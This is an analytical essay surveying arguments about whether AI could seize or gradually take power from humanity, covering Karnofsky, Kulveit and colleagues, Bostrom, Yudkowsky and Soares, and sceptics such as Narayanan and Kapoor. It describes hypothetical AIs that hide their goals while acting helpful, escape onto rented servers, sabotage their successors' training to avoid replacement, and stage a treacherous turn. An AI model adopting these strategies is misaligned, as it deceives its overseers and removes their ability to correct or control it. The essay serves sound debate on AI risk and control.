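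Once established, the headquarters could protect itself the way small countries do. It would have some weapons and human supporters, and nobody could be sure how serious the threat was, so governments might hesitate to attack.

Only the last step, military superiority, may call for inventions, and even that depends on the method. Karnofsky lists several:

- The AIs could break into computers around the world until they can disable or control most other people's equipment. This requires no inventions, only a great deal of hacking.
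- They could use drones, aircraft and robots that people have already put under AI control. This also requires no inventions.
- They could manufacture overwhelming amounts of military equipment. Existing designs might be good enough, but the AIs would need factories, raw materials and either human workers or robots that can replace them.
- They could develop new weapons, including biological ones. This requires original research and experiments.

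Without new weapons or factories of their own, the AIs would have to defeat humanity with equipment that humans had supplied. How capable they would need to be depends mostly on how much of this equipment they had. Karnofsky expects them to have a lot, because companies and armies will find AI too useful to keep away from their machines.

He also considers a world where people are more careful and run only a few human-level AIs. He thinks this might be more dangerous in some ways, and quotes the researcher Carl Shulman's phrase "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". The tinder is all the computing power that people are not using for human-level AI. A single AI that broke into enough servers to make a few copies of itself could recruit some allies, earn money and rent more machines, and from outside this might look like an ordinary trading firm. The spare computing power does exist,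 since the five leading AI developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power. But the escaped AI would start with almost nothing, so until it grew it would face all the difficulties of the lone attacker.

Karnofsky concedes that there would be warning signs but doubts they would help much. He points out that in civil wars and revolutions, people can go from peace to fighting very quickly once they see a chance of winning.

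### Waiting to be put in charge

The easiest way for an AI to get control of equipment is for people to hand it over. In the 2025 interview, Karnofsky said that in many ways the best strategy for a misaligned AI is to "do absolutely nothing" except wait and be as helpful, harmless and honest as it can. He argued that people would then put it in charge of more and more, and would keep making AI more capable without any prompting. Eventually it would be writing everyone's code and running most organisations, so the outcome would be settled before any conflict began.

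This strategy removes most of the steps in the 2022 account, including finding secret allies and setting up a hidden headquarters, because people trust the AI with their money and machines. The AI only has to be useful enough for people to rely on it and patient enough not to act too soon.

But waiting is risky for the AI. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that a developer might replace it with a newer model that has different goals, and Karnofsky agreed that this could give the AI a deadline. The AI might respond by quietly interfering with the training of its successors so that they would share its goals or at least make deals with it. This would be hard because the AI would have to solve for itself some of the alignment problem that its developers have not solved. Progress by safety researchers would add to the pressure on the AI.

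Sotala concluded that weak AIs might attack early out of a similar fear of rivals. Karnofsky thinks an early attack would usually be a mistake. He calls a biological weapon one of the worst strategies, unless it were far more destructive than any known pandemic, because it would enrage people and leave them in control, and they would then trust AI less and give it less to do. If he is right, the skills that matter most for mass killing are of little use for takeover, and a patient AI might not use them. But Karnofsky also expects some AIs to act foolishly, so some might attack early anyway.

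The more copies of a misaligned AI there are, the harder it is for all of them to hide their goals while they wait to act. Suppose a million copies are running and each has a one-in-a-million chance per day of doing something that reveals its real goals. About one copy a day would then expose the others. In the 2022 essay, Karnofsky expected such incidents but thought most of the world would keep using AI anyway. He has since said that people might not even recognise them, because many customers use AI under agreements that require the developer to delete all records of what it did. If something terrible happened at one of these customers, investigators might blame the human user and never find out that the AI had acted on its own.

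### Losing control without a seizure

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could lose control without any AI plotting against it, any sudden jump in ability or any cooperation among AIs. Each system might do just what its owner asked, so they would not all be misaligned in the usual sense, yet people could end up with as little control as after a takeover.

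Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well today partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy. They think these systems' dependence on human work matters at least as much. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy. Companies produce what people want because people have money, which they have largely because employers need them.

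Governments depend on people in a similar way. They need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which gives them a reason to educate their citizens and listen to them. Soldiers can also refuse to fire on a crowd. States that live on oil revenue need taxpayers less, so they have less reason to listen to their citizens. A government that drew its revenue from AI companies and policed its streets with machines would depend on its people even less.

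Competition would push firms and countries to delegate decisions to AI, because those that refused would tend to lose influence. A firm that insisted on human approval for every decision would lose business to firms that let AI decide faster, and a country that kept humans in charge of its defence might fall behind its rivals.

A remedy in one area can make problems in another worse. If AI took most jobs, for example, a government could tax the AI companies and pay everyone an income. People would then depend on the state for their income, but the state would no longer depend on their work or taxes. Kulveit and colleagues call this "shifting the burden".

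Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a milder and a more severe result. In *relative disempowerment*, people may be richer than ever but have little say in what the economy produces or what governments do, which is close to what Bales calls disenfranchisement. In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and materials. Kulveit and colleagues think this could plausibly end in human extinction.

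An AI needs less ability to cause catastrophe if people have already delegated control to it. For example, an AI that operates a power grid already has the passwords, so it can shut the grid down without defeating the people who defend it. Gradual disempowerment requires only that AI do most work as well as a skilled person and more cheaply, which is the lowest level on the scale of capability. But AI would have to do this across almost the whole of society, including policing, law and a great deal of physical work, so an AI that was brilliant only at programming would not make people unnecessary.

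A misaligned AI could benefit from all this without having caused it. By the time it acted, people might already have given up the work, skills and positions they would have used to resist it.

### Whether people could take power back

People can, at least in principle, take back power they have delegated to an AI, unlike power it has taken by force. For example, a bank can stop using an AI to approve loans, and a parliament can ban AI from the army.

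The philosopher Petr Jedlička argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that gradual scenarios wrongly leave out this kind of response. He notes that in Kulveit and colleagues' account, feedback always makes matters worse and society slides towards catastrophe with no serious opposition. In his view, people in real societies interpret technological change, organise for and against it, and sometimes alter its direction. He borrows an image from Roland's *War and Technology* (2016), in which a technology opens a door and people decide whether to walk through. Jedlička expects major social conflict over AI, perhaps provoked by the mere prospect of very advanced systems, and thinks some trends could stop or reverse as a result.

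Mass job loss gives good reason to doubt that gradual disempowerment would run smoothly to its end. It would be very visible, and the millions of people affected would have a strong motive to act while they could still vote and strike. Kulveit and colleagues consider this kind of resistance, but argue that companies enriched by AI would use their money to influence laws and public opinion, and that strikes and protests lose their force once employers and governments can manage without the people involved.

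Conflict also doesn't always slow a technology down. Jedlička's own historical account includes the Manhattan Project, whose success led governments to spend far more on military science. A country that feared its neighbour's AI-run army might give its own AI more authority, even if its citizens objected.

Much therefore depends on when people try to withdraw the power. Suppose a tax authority replaces its inspectors with AI. In the first year it can reverse the decision by calling the inspectors back. After fifteen years the inspectors have retired. Universities have also stopped training new ones, perhaps long before, because students avoid professions they expect AI to take over. The minister still has the legal right to switch the AI off, but the government could then not collect most of its taxes.

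A misaligned AI that was only waiting would benefit from this delay, since its good behaviour would give people no special reason to reverse course early. It would still be exposed to opposition to AI in general. Voters angry about unemployment, for example, might restrict all AI systems, including one that nobody suspected of being misaligned.

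## The view that one AI far smarter than humanity would win

Some writers think a single AI could become so much more capable than people that no law or army would stop it. It wouldn't need large numbers at the start or have to wait for people to put it in charge. By contrast, voters could stop a workforce of human-level AIs by restricting it in time.

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) make this case at length. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Soares is its president. *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, The Argument's review of the 2025 book, gives the book's first premise as the claim that a superintelligent AI could destroy humanity if it wanted to. One can judge that premise without settling the book's other main argument, that such an AI would be misaligned.

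Both books argue from humanity's dominance over other animals. Bostrom (2009), in a short essay also titled *Superintelligence*, wrote that people owe this dominance to their brains, not to strong muscles or sharp teeth. *Superintelligence FAQ*, a 2016 introduction loosely adapted from Bostrom's book, notes that lions are bigger, stronger and faster than people, yet people keep them in zoos. A mind with a similar lead over people might control them as completely, although Ernest Davis's example of elephants shows that a bigger brain doesn't always bring power.

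### Six superpowers

*Superintelligence 8* gives the use that Bostrom sees in a takeover for each of his six superpowers:

| Superpower | What the AI would use it for |
| --- | --- |
| Improving its own intelligence | gaining further abilities |
| Strategy | reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition |
| Social manipulation | winning support, influencing decisions, talking its way out of confinement |
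| Hacking | stealing money, computers and infrastructure, or escaping |
| Technological research | building weapons, surveillance systems and space transport |
| Economic productivity | earning money to spend on the takeover |

An AI wouldn't need all six capabilities to start with, because some of them can produce the others. An AI outstanding at AI research but socially clumsy could design itself better social skills. One good only at making money could rent computers and pay specialists. The first route is much more direct, since the second works only as long as other people are willing to sell.

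A superpower has to exceed the combined ability of the rest of civilisation, so an AI with the economic superpower would already produce more than everyone else together. It is unsurprising that such an AI could gain control. The difficult part of the argument is explaining how any AI would get its first superpower.

### From seed AI to open attack

Bostrom argues that an AI would become this smart by improving itself. His takeover scenario has four phases. The first begins when researchers build a "seed AI" that can help improve its own design, though people still do most of the work. In the second phase, the AI becomes the main source of its own improvement, and its intelligence rises very quickly.

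*Superintelligence FAQ* illustrates how sudden this could be. Its imaginary AI takes nine days to make a breakthrough in AI research, and each breakthrough lets it finish the next in about 10% less time. The total time for all the breakthroughs, including the first and however many follow, is then:

9 + 8.1 + 7.29 + … = 9 ÷ 0.1 = 90 days

An AI that started on 1 January would be making breakthroughs every second by the end of March, and would stop only at some physical limit. This assumes that every breakthrough is equally hard. If each one took 11% more work than the one before, the extra difficulty would cancel the extra speed, and the AI would keep making one breakthrough every nine days.

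In the third phase, covert preparation, the AI makes a long-term plan, pretends to be friendly and escapes from its developers if it needs to. Bostrom gives the example of an AI whose goal is to please its sponsor. It works out that the best way to do this is to turn the sponsor into "a grinning idiot", which the sponsor would not want. If the AI was still weak, it might hide this idea until nobody could resist. Bostrom uses the term "treacherous turn" for the moment when the AI stops pretending.

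The last phase is open action, in which the AI might begin by killing people so that they can't oppose it.

Karnofsky's patient AIs also hide their goals, but they gain power because people hand them more and more of the economy. Bostrom's AI gains power mainly by becoming more intelligent, so it might need far less time to prepare and give people much less warning.

### Decisive strategic advantage

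The takeover succeeds if the AI reaches a decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's term for a lead big enough for world domination. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) proposes a more exact test, which a side passes if it has an effective countermeasure to every possible move by its opponents. A country with by far the strongest army would fail this test if a rival could still destroy its cities with nuclear missiles.

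An AI with such an advantage could set up what Bostrom calls a *singleton*, a world order with one decision-maker at the top that can prevent any threat to its supremacy. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes how the holder of such an advantage could use threats or military action to shut down every other AI programme, which would prevent any rival AI from developing.

Bostrom's claim that any attempt to stop an AI with a decisive strategic advantage will fail is true by definition. The claim that needs an argument is that great intelligence would give an AI this advantage. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of Bostrom's case, restates it as numbered propositions. The first is a version of this claim, that a system with sufficient intelligence relative to others will determine the fate of the world. The paper also points out that Bostrom never defines intelligence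 in a measurable way, which makes it hard to say how much would be sufficient.

In the comments on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), from the same reading group, readers discussed the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires, in which Cortés and Pizarro each defeated millions of people with a few hundred soldiers. Some objected that many local rebels had joined the Spanish and that European diseases had killed many of their opponents. A later commenter replied that an AI could have human allies too, perhaps by advising one side in a world war and ending up in charge afterward. The conquests suggest that a small force can beat a very large one, but the Spanish had better weapons and immunity to the diseases, not greater intelligence. An AI would still have to turn its intelligence into advantages of that kind.

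The other case was the United States just after the Second World War, when no other country had atomic bombs. One reader thought the United States could have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities. Another doubted this, because the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory and most of its industry to Germany a few years earlier. Grace added that even if the United States could have done it, a small group inside the bomb project could hardly have done it alone.

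Grace's discussion also includes a rough estimate that a team with a $1 billion budget would have to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. The AI researcher Paul Christiano added that a 1,000-fold increase would leave such a team smaller than the world's armed forces. AI developers have grown much larger since then. OpenAI's $9 billion a year for research and training compute, multiplied by 1,000, would be $9 trillion, more than all the world's governments spend on defence.

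Christiano thought a company that rich would be more likely to have its property seized than to conquer anyone. But he agreed with Bostrom that a very fast rise in AI ability could bring a decisive strategic advantage, especially if it took most of the world by surprise. Without such a rise, he saw little reason to treat AI differently from other technologies.

More recent work gives several reasons to doubt that a lead would be large enough to win. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), AI may improve in steps so small that no new system could defeat people who have the previous one. Progress in robotics has been comparatively slow, which could delay the mass production of new weapons, and rivals may be able to steal the leader's models. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) argues that there may be no fixed level of ability at which an AI becomes dominant,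 since its competitors keep developing strengths of their own. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda by people who take the danger seriously, lists as open questions what a decisive strategic advantage would look like and what level of intelligence it would require.

These doubts are about winning against opponents. Bostrom thinks that an AI with no opponents would need surprisingly little ability. He concludes that human intelligence is already enough for a patient, well-coordinated agent with no rivals to spread eventually through much of the reachable universe. The AI in his scenario therefore needs most of its intelligence to beat the opposition, and how much it needs depends on how strong the opposition is.

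### Predicting the winner without the moves

Bostrom's phases don't specify how the AI would win. Yudkowsky and Soares tell a detailed story about a fictional AI called Sable, but only as an illustration. They think anyone can foresee that the AI would win, but nobody can foresee how.

Yudkowsky and Soares explain this with chess in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on the book's companion site. The chess program Stockfish 17 plays far better than any human. If they played against it, they couldn't predict its moves, because they would have to play as well as it does. But they could easily predict that they would lose.

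Yudkowsky had made the same argument years earlier in the essay *Belief in Intelligence*, using the example of a friend driving you to the airport through a city you have never visited. You can't predict whether the car will turn left or right at the next junction, but you are confident that you will reach the airport. To be that confident, you have to know that the friend wants you to catch your flight, plans well enough to get you there and knows the city.

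Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* names this state of mind after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who found that he could not write a convincing story about a character much more intelligent than himself. The article includes a thought experiment about Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Suppose that on each turn you assign a probability to every move Deep Blue might make, and a second player, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random according to your probabilities.

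Your forecast of the next move is the same for both players, but you would expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, it has probably found something you missed, and your position is worse than you realised. The same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder. Knowing that a player is competent and is trying to win therefore gives you information that isn't in any list of its likely moves.

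Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, offers a proof that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a system smarter than humans (Yampolskiy 2019). This supports only half of the argument, because an AI with unpredictable moves could still lose. The claim that it would win needs separate support.

### How far a takeover resembles chess

People are confident that Stockfish will beat strong chess players because it has done so many times, and they knew Kasparov was good because he kept winning. No AI has a record of taking over the world, so Yudkowsky and Soares have to rely on a general belief that greater intelligence wins.

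Chess supports part of that belief. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* and the discussion under it point out that the program still misjudges some positions that people understand. In a "fortress", for example, the weaker side arranges its pieces so that the stronger side can't break through, but Stockfish may still rate the position as winning for the stronger side. Stockfish dominates human players despite these errors, so an AI with a few blind spots might be able to dominate people too.

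Adding more human players doesn't seem to help either. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* imagines all the world's grandmasters spending a whole day together on each move against AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess in less than 24 hours. Nobody has tried this, but the writer would bet his life savings on AlphaZero. But chess is an unusually bad game for a crowd, because any number of grandmasters still get only one move at a time. In a real conflict, thousands of groups could act at once, and it might take only one of them to cut the AI's power.

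Unlike in chess, where the players know all the rules and the better one wins by working out more of their consequences, nobody knows all the rules of the real world. An AI might find actions that people don't know are possible, just as humans built nuclear weapons, which lions could never have imagined. But it might also be wrong about how a new material or a frightened general will behave, and only be able to find out by trying.

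Unlike chess players, people who are losing to an AI can also change some of the rules. In the comments on *Superintelligence 8*, one reader worries about an AI so good at trading shares that it collects trillions of dollars. Another replies that the world would sooner close its stock markets, or make everyone trade in person and on paper, than allow this.

Chess players start with equal forces, whereas an AI would start without an army, land or legal rights. Even a very strong chess program loses to a decent player if it starts with too few pieces. This unequal start may be the most serious difference, because predicting that a superintelligence would win requires knowing that its skill outweighs its handicap, and nobody has measured either.

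In chess, both players can also see the whole board, but an AI planning a takeover might not know which of its messages people were reading, or whether an unguarded server was a trap. People wouldn't know the AI's plans either, and Bostrom's third phase depends on their not knowing. Hidden information might favour either side, but it makes long plans less reliable.

*How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* describes a general form of this objection. In an unpredictable environment, the number of possibilities grows so quickly that, past a certain point, a more intelligent planner gains little by considering more of them. One reply in the discussion of *Superintelligence is not omniscience* is that an agent can steer a chaotic system with very small pushes. But the agent has to know exactly how the system works and what state it is in, which is rarely possible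 with a society.

A comment under *Belief in Intelligence* gives a better reply. A thermostat can keep a room at 20°C without forecasting the weather, because it keeps measuring the temperature and correcting it. An AI could similarly drop plans that weren't working and try others. But a thermostat can't keep a room warm if the heater is too weak for the cold outside. An AI also might not get many chances to correct its mistakes, since people might shut it down after the first failed attempt they noticed.

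Arbital acknowledges one exception to the argument, which is a very simple, closed game where people may already know the best way to play, so greater intelligence gives no advantage. A superintelligence could not beat a careful child at noughts and crosses, for example. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that a conflict over the world would be complicated enough to allow moves nobody had considered. That seems right for an AI that already has access to the internet, money and thousands of users, but it is much less clear for an AI on a single disconnected computer that its operators can switch off.

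### Whether it would need a civilisation behind it

One objection to this view is that no single person, however intelligent, could conquer the world from an empty field. *Superintelligence FAQ* illustrates the objection with lions, which humanity as a whole controls easily, although a pack of them would tear apart one person with no tools. It answers that a superintelligence would not be in that person's position because it would have all of human civilisation to act through.

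On the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares give three answers of their own. The first is that an AI can be copied. Getting computers to do something at all is the hard part, and they can usually do it quickly and in large quantities soon after. For example, only the most powerful computers could recognise speech or draw three-dimensional scenes in real time at first, but ordinary ones could a few years later. A human society needs decades to raise and train each new generation, while a trained AI can have as many equally capable copies as there are computers to run them, so it could become a civilisation if winning required one.

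The second answer is that an AI could use human industry until it had built its own. It could run on our computer chips before it had worked out how to make them. It could use existing robots to build better robot factories, and use those to build the next generation, until it no longer needed people. Yudkowsky and Soares note that humanity built its civilisation starting with nothing on the savannah, so a superintelligence that started with modern factories should find the job easier.

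An AI trained on human writing would start with much of the knowledge that early humans lacked. Another reader of *Superintelligence 8* remarks that people 20,000 years ago had much the same brains as we do but could do very little by comparison, because later generations accumulated most of humanity's knowledge and tools. But early humans took tens of thousands of years to gain their power, and nobody owned the savannah or could switch them off. Today's factories belong to people who may notice what the machines are making, so the AI would need to deceive, pay or overpower them.

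*Superintelligence FAQ* doesn't really deal with this problem either. It describes a virus that infects every computer in the world, including the ones that aim nuclear weapons, but this assumes that an attacker can reach those computers through the internet. It also mentions Satoshi Nakamoto, the unidentified inventor of Bitcoin, who became a multibillionaire after posting a design on an online forum. Nakamoto is a good example of someone getting rich anonymously, but Bitcoin became valuable only because many other people chose to buy it, and an AI could not count on that.

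The third answer is that each running copy of an AI might be far more capable than any human, so Yudkowsky and Soares give little weight to comparing the number of copies with the population of a country. This is a fair objection to the view that a takeover needs a certain number of copies. It is a weaker response to the worry about factories and armies, because even a brilliant AI would still have to acquire equipment if it had none.

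### Sufficient but not necessary

Yudkowsky and Soares define two terms for very capable AI in *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?*, another page on the site. A *superhuman* AI is clearly better overall at solving problems than the most intelligent individual humans, though perhaps only slightly. A *superintelligent* AI is so far ahead that neither individuals nor "real-world groups of humans" can compete with it in any practically important domain.

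The second definition nearly settles the argument by itself. War, business and politics are all practically important, so if no human group could compete in any of them, people would lose. Defenders of the view still need to show that a machine could meet this definition. A critic who thinks power depends on trust and resources can accept that machines will be far better than people at mathematics and engineering, and still deny that they will be unbeatable in politics.

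The claim that a superintelligence would win doesn't imply that only a superintelligence could. Yudkowsky and Soares say that superintelligence is "plausibly overkill" and that a less capable AI could cause human extinction. The AIs in their takeover story start out only slightly smarter than people. Bostrom also argues that superintelligence would be sufficient, without showing that a weaker AI would fail. *AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent*, an online essay that calls many of Yudkowsky and Soares's arguments bad but their conclusion likely true, goes further and suggests that a small but consistent lead over people would be enough.

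Karnofsky's scenario of an army of human-level AIs is therefore compatible with Yudkowsky and Soares's view. Refuting them requires showing that even a vastly superior AI might lose. But showing that superintelligence is unlikely to exist soon would be little comfort if a merely superhuman AI is enough to cause catastrophe.

### A plan that nobody can test

If no one can know how a superintelligence would win, it is hard to see what evidence could count against the claim that it would. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who founded the AI company Mechanize, complain that Yudkowsky and Soares offer parables instead of a theory that data could prove wrong. Their complaint is mainly about the book's argument that AI will be misaligned, but it also applies to the claim about power. Someone making that claim can answer every proposed human defence by saying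 that a superintelligence would find a way around it.

Yudkowsky replies in his essay on Kasparov that someone who believes Kasparov is the better player can't say which moves he will make, but does predict that he will win, and would be wrong if he lost. In the same way, the claim that a superintelligence would defeat humanity rules out a human victory. Yudkowsky and Soares also say that their case needs no detailed theory of intelligence, just as people can see a truck coming towards them without knowing how its engine works.

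This is a good answer to the charge that the claim is empty, but it doesn't make the claim testable in practice. Anyone can test a prediction about chess by watching another game, but testing this claim would require a fight with a superintelligence, which people could not repeat if they lost. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this, and it is one of their main reasons for alarm. They warn that safety methods tested before an AI is able to kill everyone will have to work on the first try once it is able to.

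Barnett and colleagues doubt that the line is so sharp. They compare future AIs to Microsoft, which would be difficult for anyone to shut down but can't take over the world. If AIs spend years at that intermediate level, people could see how much power each gain in intelligence brings and correct problems as they appear. This would be evidence about the claim, although a misaligned AI might make it misleading by hiding its abilities. If Bostrom's second phase took only weeks, people would have hardly any time to learn from AIs at the intermediate level.

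The opposite claim, that people would hold out against a superintelligence, is just as untested, which is a reason for both sides to be less confident.

Leaving the plan unspecified also makes defense harder, since people can't guard against steps they don't know about. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, observes that writers mostly describe the danger of extinction in vague terms, and proposes tracing each risk step by step from an AI's abilities to the final harm, to find places where people could intervene. If the chess comparison is right, this will help only to a limited extent, because a more intelligent opponent would avoid the defended route and take another. But some steps may be common to nearly all routes. Any AI needs computers to run on, for example, so guarding them closely would make many plans harder, including ones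 nobody has thought of.

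## The view that intelligence alone does not give power

Any AI needs computers, money and cooperation, and at the start people control all of them. Sceptics conclude that an AI could be more intelligent than everyone alive and still have no power over anyone. Their slogan, "intelligence isn't power", is also the title of a podcast interview with the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, *Intelligence Isn't Power* (The Ezra Klein Show, 2026).

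The view that intelligence alone does not give power covers three separate claims. Some sceptics think power comes from other people's trust and obedience, which intelligence alone can't secure. Others think an AI can do only what its access permits, and people decide how much access it gets. A third group thinks extra intelligence adds little to long-range plans because the world is too unpredictable. These claims are independent, so an argument that refutes one may not refute the others.

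### Authority and trust

In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) recalls defining intelligence in a conversation as the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The other person asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel adds that, by the same definition, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived.

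If intelligence instead means skill with abstract ideas, the most intelligent people, such as physicists, don't run the world. Patel suspects that extreme power correlates with this kind of intelligence even less than with height.

People can easily switch between two definitions of intelligence when arguing about AI. One is the ability to get what you want. A superintelligence would then win by definition, but progress in mathematics and programming doesn't show that such a thing is coming. The other is abstract reasoning, which machines are clearly gaining, but whether it will bring them power is an open question. Patel argues that developers are making AI smarter by training it on economically valuable tasks such as coding, and that skill at these tasks is only loosely connected with power.

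Patel thinks power comes mostly from the authority and trust to get many people to work with you. Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the US government legitimate, and that government gives its president a lot of authority. Patel thinks games such as Go and Diplomacy give people the wrong intuitions about power, since their designers meant them to reward strategic reasoning.

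In *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama responds to an engineer at a leading AI company who had suggested that AI would soon bring clean drinking water to struggling cities in poor countries. He argues that people already know what a good water system looks like, but residents don't want to pay more for water, unionised workers fear losing their jobs, and shopkeepers don't want the street dug up. In some cities, armed gangs buy water where it is cheap and resell it at extortionate prices. Fukuyama thinks a superintelligent machine might understand these obstacles but would have "no way of overcoming" them.

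That goes too far, since many cities have working water systems, and somebody overcame similar opposition to build them. An AI with money could compensate the workers or pay off the gangs. The example also concerns building something that needs wide consent. Lack of authority is a much bigger obstacle to ruling people than to killing them, because an attacker would not need the residents' consent to poison the water or shut down the pumps.

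The most direct reply to Patel is that winning trust is also a skill, and an AI could learn it. Patel accepts this, writing that whatever skills and drives Trump has could exist in a digital mind. A reader of Patel's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum adds that different people have different talents, so a brilliant physicist may be socially inept, while a gifted politician may have no idea what physics could do for him. An AI could have both kinds of understanding, and thousands of copies could work together.

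The blogger theahura (2026) suggests in *AI is not a normal technology* that developers could teach an AI such skills by paying people to record themselves doing any job, including management, and adding the recordings to the training data. This could probably teach an AI to run a meeting or calm an angry customer. It seems less promising for teaching an AI to seize a country, because there are few examples and the people involved rarely record the important parts.

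Stalin built up his authority over years in a party post that let him appoint officials, who then owed him their jobs. This supports the reply to Patel, since it shows that skill can produce authority. But even an AI with the same skills couldn't legally hold such a post. It would have to work through a human who did, and that person might stop cooperating.

Many people with a politician's talents never come close to power. An AI as skilled as the best politician alive might therefore still have poor odds of gaining it, although many copies could try in many places at once.

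A different reply is that we can learn little from differences among people about a mind far outside the human range. Power may depend heavily on intelligence even if the most powerful people are not the most intelligent. In the same way, almost all professional basketball players are tall, though the tallest are not usually the best. One reader of Patel's essay asks whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president.

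oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, adds that powerful people do make full use of intelligence, in the only way open to them: they hire the physicists. This is true, but it partly supports Patel, because the person who does the hiring already has money or office. The physicists of the Manhattan Project built the most powerful weapon in history, and politicians decided what to do with it. The example helps the other side only if the AI can be the employer as well as the physicist.

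### Firms instead of a lone genius

Patel forecasts that automated firms, rather than a single AI that outthinks everyone, will "outcompete everyone else in normal capitalist ways". To support this, he cites the economist Garett Jones, who reports that a person's IQ is only modestly correlated with their income, but a country's average IQ is strongly correlated with how well the country does. Researchers dispute the national figures. The explanation would be that intelligent people benefit their neighbours, because they cooperate and save more and can organise large projects together.

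Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor and lies in an unmarked grave. But Britain had many people like him, and Patel thinks this helped it build a global empire.

Another reader of Patel's essay argues that if groups matter more than individuals, human society should be compared with a society of AIs. The reader notes that one AI is already a collective, because it can copy itself and transfer memories between copies. AIs can also communicate more easily with each other than with people. The copies might not cooperate, but Patel's argument gives no reason to think a large population of AIs would be weak.

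His example is also not reassuring. The peoples Britain conquered lost to a society with more inventors, factories and ships rather than to a genius who outthought them, but that did not leave them any freer. Patel's automated firms resemble Karnofsky's "virtual economy" and the businesses in *Gradual Disempowerment*, although Patel's essay doesn't say how people would fare in competition with them. In the introduction to Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, he describes future AIs as swamping humans "in population size and cognitive power" and treats their behaviour towards people as an important open question.

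In *AI as Social Technology*, a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi deny that AI holds out the promise of a "truly post-human bureaucracy". If they are right, people would remain inside the automated firms, where they could notice trouble and refuse to go along with it.

### What an AI is allowed to touch

The second claim is about permissions and only indirectly about trust. A bank clerk whom every colleague trusts may still be unable to open the vault. In *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor make the fullest case that people can limit AI by restricting its permissions. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect very large effects, but over decades.

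Narayanan and Kapoor replace the word "intelligence" with "capability", which is roughly how well a system can perform tasks, and "power", which is the ability to modify one's environment. People today have nearly the same biology as their distant ancestors but can alter the planet's climate. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute this difference in power to knowledge, tools and technology.

They then divide the fear about AI into two causal steps:

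1. Growing capability gives AI systems more and more power.
2. That power leads to a loss of human control.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capability will probably keep growing indefinitely, but they prefer to prevent even very capable systems from gaining much power. In their view, people who worry about superintelligence have given up on limiting AI's power and instead try to prevent powerful AI from causing harm by giving it the right goals.

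The methods come mostly from older engineering. Under the principle of *least privilege*, for example, each program gets only the access its task requires. An AI that pays a company's bills might be able to prepare payments to existing suppliers but not to add a new one. Auditors can examine the AI periodically, monitoring software can alert a person when the AI behaves oddly, and a circuit breaker can halt it automatically once it crosses a set limit. Narayanan and Kapoor don't want a human to approve every action, because the human would either approve actions without checking them or lose business to less careful competitors.

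They also expect organisations to give a system more access only as it proves reliable. Their example is a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignores traffic laws or steals the paperclips, its owners will shut it down and redesign it, so it will never make important decisions.

This works well against a clumsy AI, but a misaligned AI that understood the test would pay for the paperclips. Developers can't tell Karnofsky's patient AI from a reliable one by its record of good behaviour. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem. Developers can look inside the system, which no employer can do with a human employee, and can use other AIs to help detect lies. Their case therefore depends on detecting deception as well as on limiting what the AI is permitted to do.

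One of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples suggests that organisations don't always wait for proof. Epic, a maker of hospital software, had a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed very accurate in the company's tests, but in actual hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. The tests had let it use information about whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which usually meant the doctor already suspected an infection. Narayanan and Kapoor use this example to explain why medicine adopts complex AI slowly, but hospitals did adopt this tool on the basis of flawed tests.

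Software also enforces most permissions, and breaking into software is one of the things AI does best. The AI that pays the bills could add a supplier without permission if it found a flaw in the payment system. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that defenders can use AI to find and fix such flaws first. Britain's experience with AI-assisted attacks partly supports both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor's limits are most reliable when an AI would need a person to do something physical, such as turn a key, to get past them.

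Companies also apply least privilege, the rule that a system gets only the access its job needs, to one deployment at a time. Suppose a thousand companies use copies of the same model, and each company follows the rule. One copy can read a law firm's email, another can order laboratory supplies, and a third can change the settings on a pump. Together the copies have a great deal of access, though no single company decided that they should. This matters only if the copies would cooperate and could find one another.

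### How fast people are granting access

oliviahelens objects that Narayanan and Kapoor describe careful institutions, while AI "has already been granted access to consequential decisions". The US armed forces use it widely, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic for unrestricted use of its leading model for all lawful purposes, which could include autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Many people let AI answer their email and text messages without checking what it writes.

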